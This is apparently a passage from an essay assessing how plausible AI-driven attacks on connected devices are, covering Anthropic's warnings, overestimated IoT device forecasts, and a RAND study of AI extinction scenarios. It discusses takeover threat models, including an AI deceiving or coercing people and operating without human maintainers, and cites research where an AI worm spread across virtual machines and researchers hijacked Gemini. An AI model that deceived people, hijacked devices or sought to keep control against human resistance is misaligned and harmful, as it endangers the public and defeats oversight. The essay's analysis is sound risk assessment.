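In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Six weeks is a significant delay in such a fast-moving business, but outsiders can't tell how much of it would have happened anyway.

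Raising alarm also carries risks for Anthropic. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", which would hurt the company far more than testing rules would. Some of those raising the alarm have also given up their jobs. The Los Angeles Times reports that Joe Benton left a safety team at Anthropic and wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition". It is hard to see how leaving would help him profit from the share sale.

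Karpf's argument is about who should regulate AI companies, and he could be right about that even if Amodei is right about the botnet. If Amodei has a motive to exaggerate, that is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on him. There is plenty of such evidence for intrusion by AI, from AISI and from Guan's team. METR's report on the Hugging Face agents also helps, although Karpf cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR isn't independent enough of Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. But the six-to-twelve-month window rests on Amodei's judgement of how fast AI is improving, which draws partly on work inside Anthropic. No outsider has confirmed that judgement, so it deserves the most skepticism.

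Security companies also gain from alarm, since they sell protection, so the doubters among them are more persuasive. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of malicious swarms "far-fetched" and complained that people can assert endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how reality gets there.

### The fifty billion devices

Some past forecasts of the number of connected devices were much too high. In 2010 Hans Vestberg, then chief executive of the telecoms equipment maker Ericsson, predicted 50 billion by 2020. Dave Evans of the network equipment maker Cisco gave the same number in a 2011 paper, *The Internet of Things*. IoT Analytics counted 21.1 billion at the end of 2025.

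Evans's forecast included phones, tablets and computers, which IoT Analytics leaves out of its 21.1 billion. With those included, the firm estimated about 21.7 billion devices for 2020, and Evans's forecast was more than twice that. Without phones and computers, IoT Analytics' projected growth of about 13 percent a year would bring the total to 50 billion around the end of 2032. Transforma Insights expects only 48 billion in 2035.

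The error is a good reason to distrust round numbers from companies that sell what they are forecasting. Ericsson and Cisco would both have profited from 50 billion devices, much as Anthropic would profit if AI became as powerful as Amodei expects.

Past overestimates of how quickly connected devices would spread are a poor guide to how quickly AI models will improve. Somebody has to make, sell and install every connected device, and customers can decide they don't need one. A single company can improve a model and offer it to millions of people within days. AISI's earlier projections of models' hacking skills have also recently proved too low.

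The forecasters were wrong about the total number of connected devices, but an attacker needs only a few million of the right kind, and those already exist. Mirai disrupted major American websites in 2016, when there were far fewer connected devices than there are now.

### What the largest scale would need

The most extreme scenario is an AI system using physical systems to wipe out humanity. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined three ways this might happen: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate. They could not show that AI would definitely be able to cause extinction in any of these ways, but they could not rule it out either.

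They concluded that an AI system would need to have human extinction as its goal, be integrated with key physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people into helping or not noticing, and be able to survive and keep operating without human maintainers.

Gaining control of key systems is difficult even across several sectors. An intruder who controls thermostats has learned nothing about railway signals or grain stores, and each sector has its own equipment, staff and manual procedures. The Polish attackers reached wind farms, heat plants and a factory on the same day, but customers barely noticed.

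Operating without maintainers is harder still, and this problem doesn't arise in smaller attacks. If an AI system turns off one family's heating, other people will still keep the power stations running. But if it shuts down heating, food and transport across a country, it is attacking the people who repair its servers, deliver fuel to the generators and replace failed parts. Guan's worm shows this dependence on a small scale. Most of its copies relied on a few powerful machines to run the model, and would have had no working model if those machines had lost electricity.

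A short attack on several sectors would not need to meet RAND's requirement, because it could be over before anything wore out. A group of people, or a misaligned agent that didn't plan ahead, could cause a week of severe disruption. The requirement applies to an AI system that tries to keep control for months or years while everyone resists. Such a system would need robots, or workers it had deceived or coerced, and better hacking alone would provide neither. Amodei's window and the NCSC's forecast are therefore weak evidence about how near the largest-scale scenario is, even if both turn out to be right.

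### The four scales compared

The table shows what people and AI systems have each demonstrated. No AI system has come up with its own purpose for turning devices against their owners at any of the four scales.

| Scale | Demonstrated by people | Demonstrated by AI systems | Argument about timing that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One home | Access, physical effect and purpose, when hackers drove Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in 2024 | Access, control of several devices and physical effect, when researchers hijacked Gemini; no persistence | The lack of a recorded case. Better hacking skills matter little, because owners already grant access |
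| One maker's or operator's fleet | All five conditions, in the attack on Lviv's heating company in 2024 | Access to industrial equipment, in simulation only | Models' growing skill at intrusion and the long life of insecure equipment |
| A mixed population from many makers | All five conditions, but only for refrigeration equipment, in France in 2026 | Access and coordination, by a worm on an isolated network of virtual machines; no physical effect | The variety of devices, set against the falling cost of studying each one |
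| Several sectors at once | Access, coordination and purpose, in Poland in 2025, with little effect on customers | None of the conditions | RAND's requirements, above all operation without human maintainers if the attack is to last |
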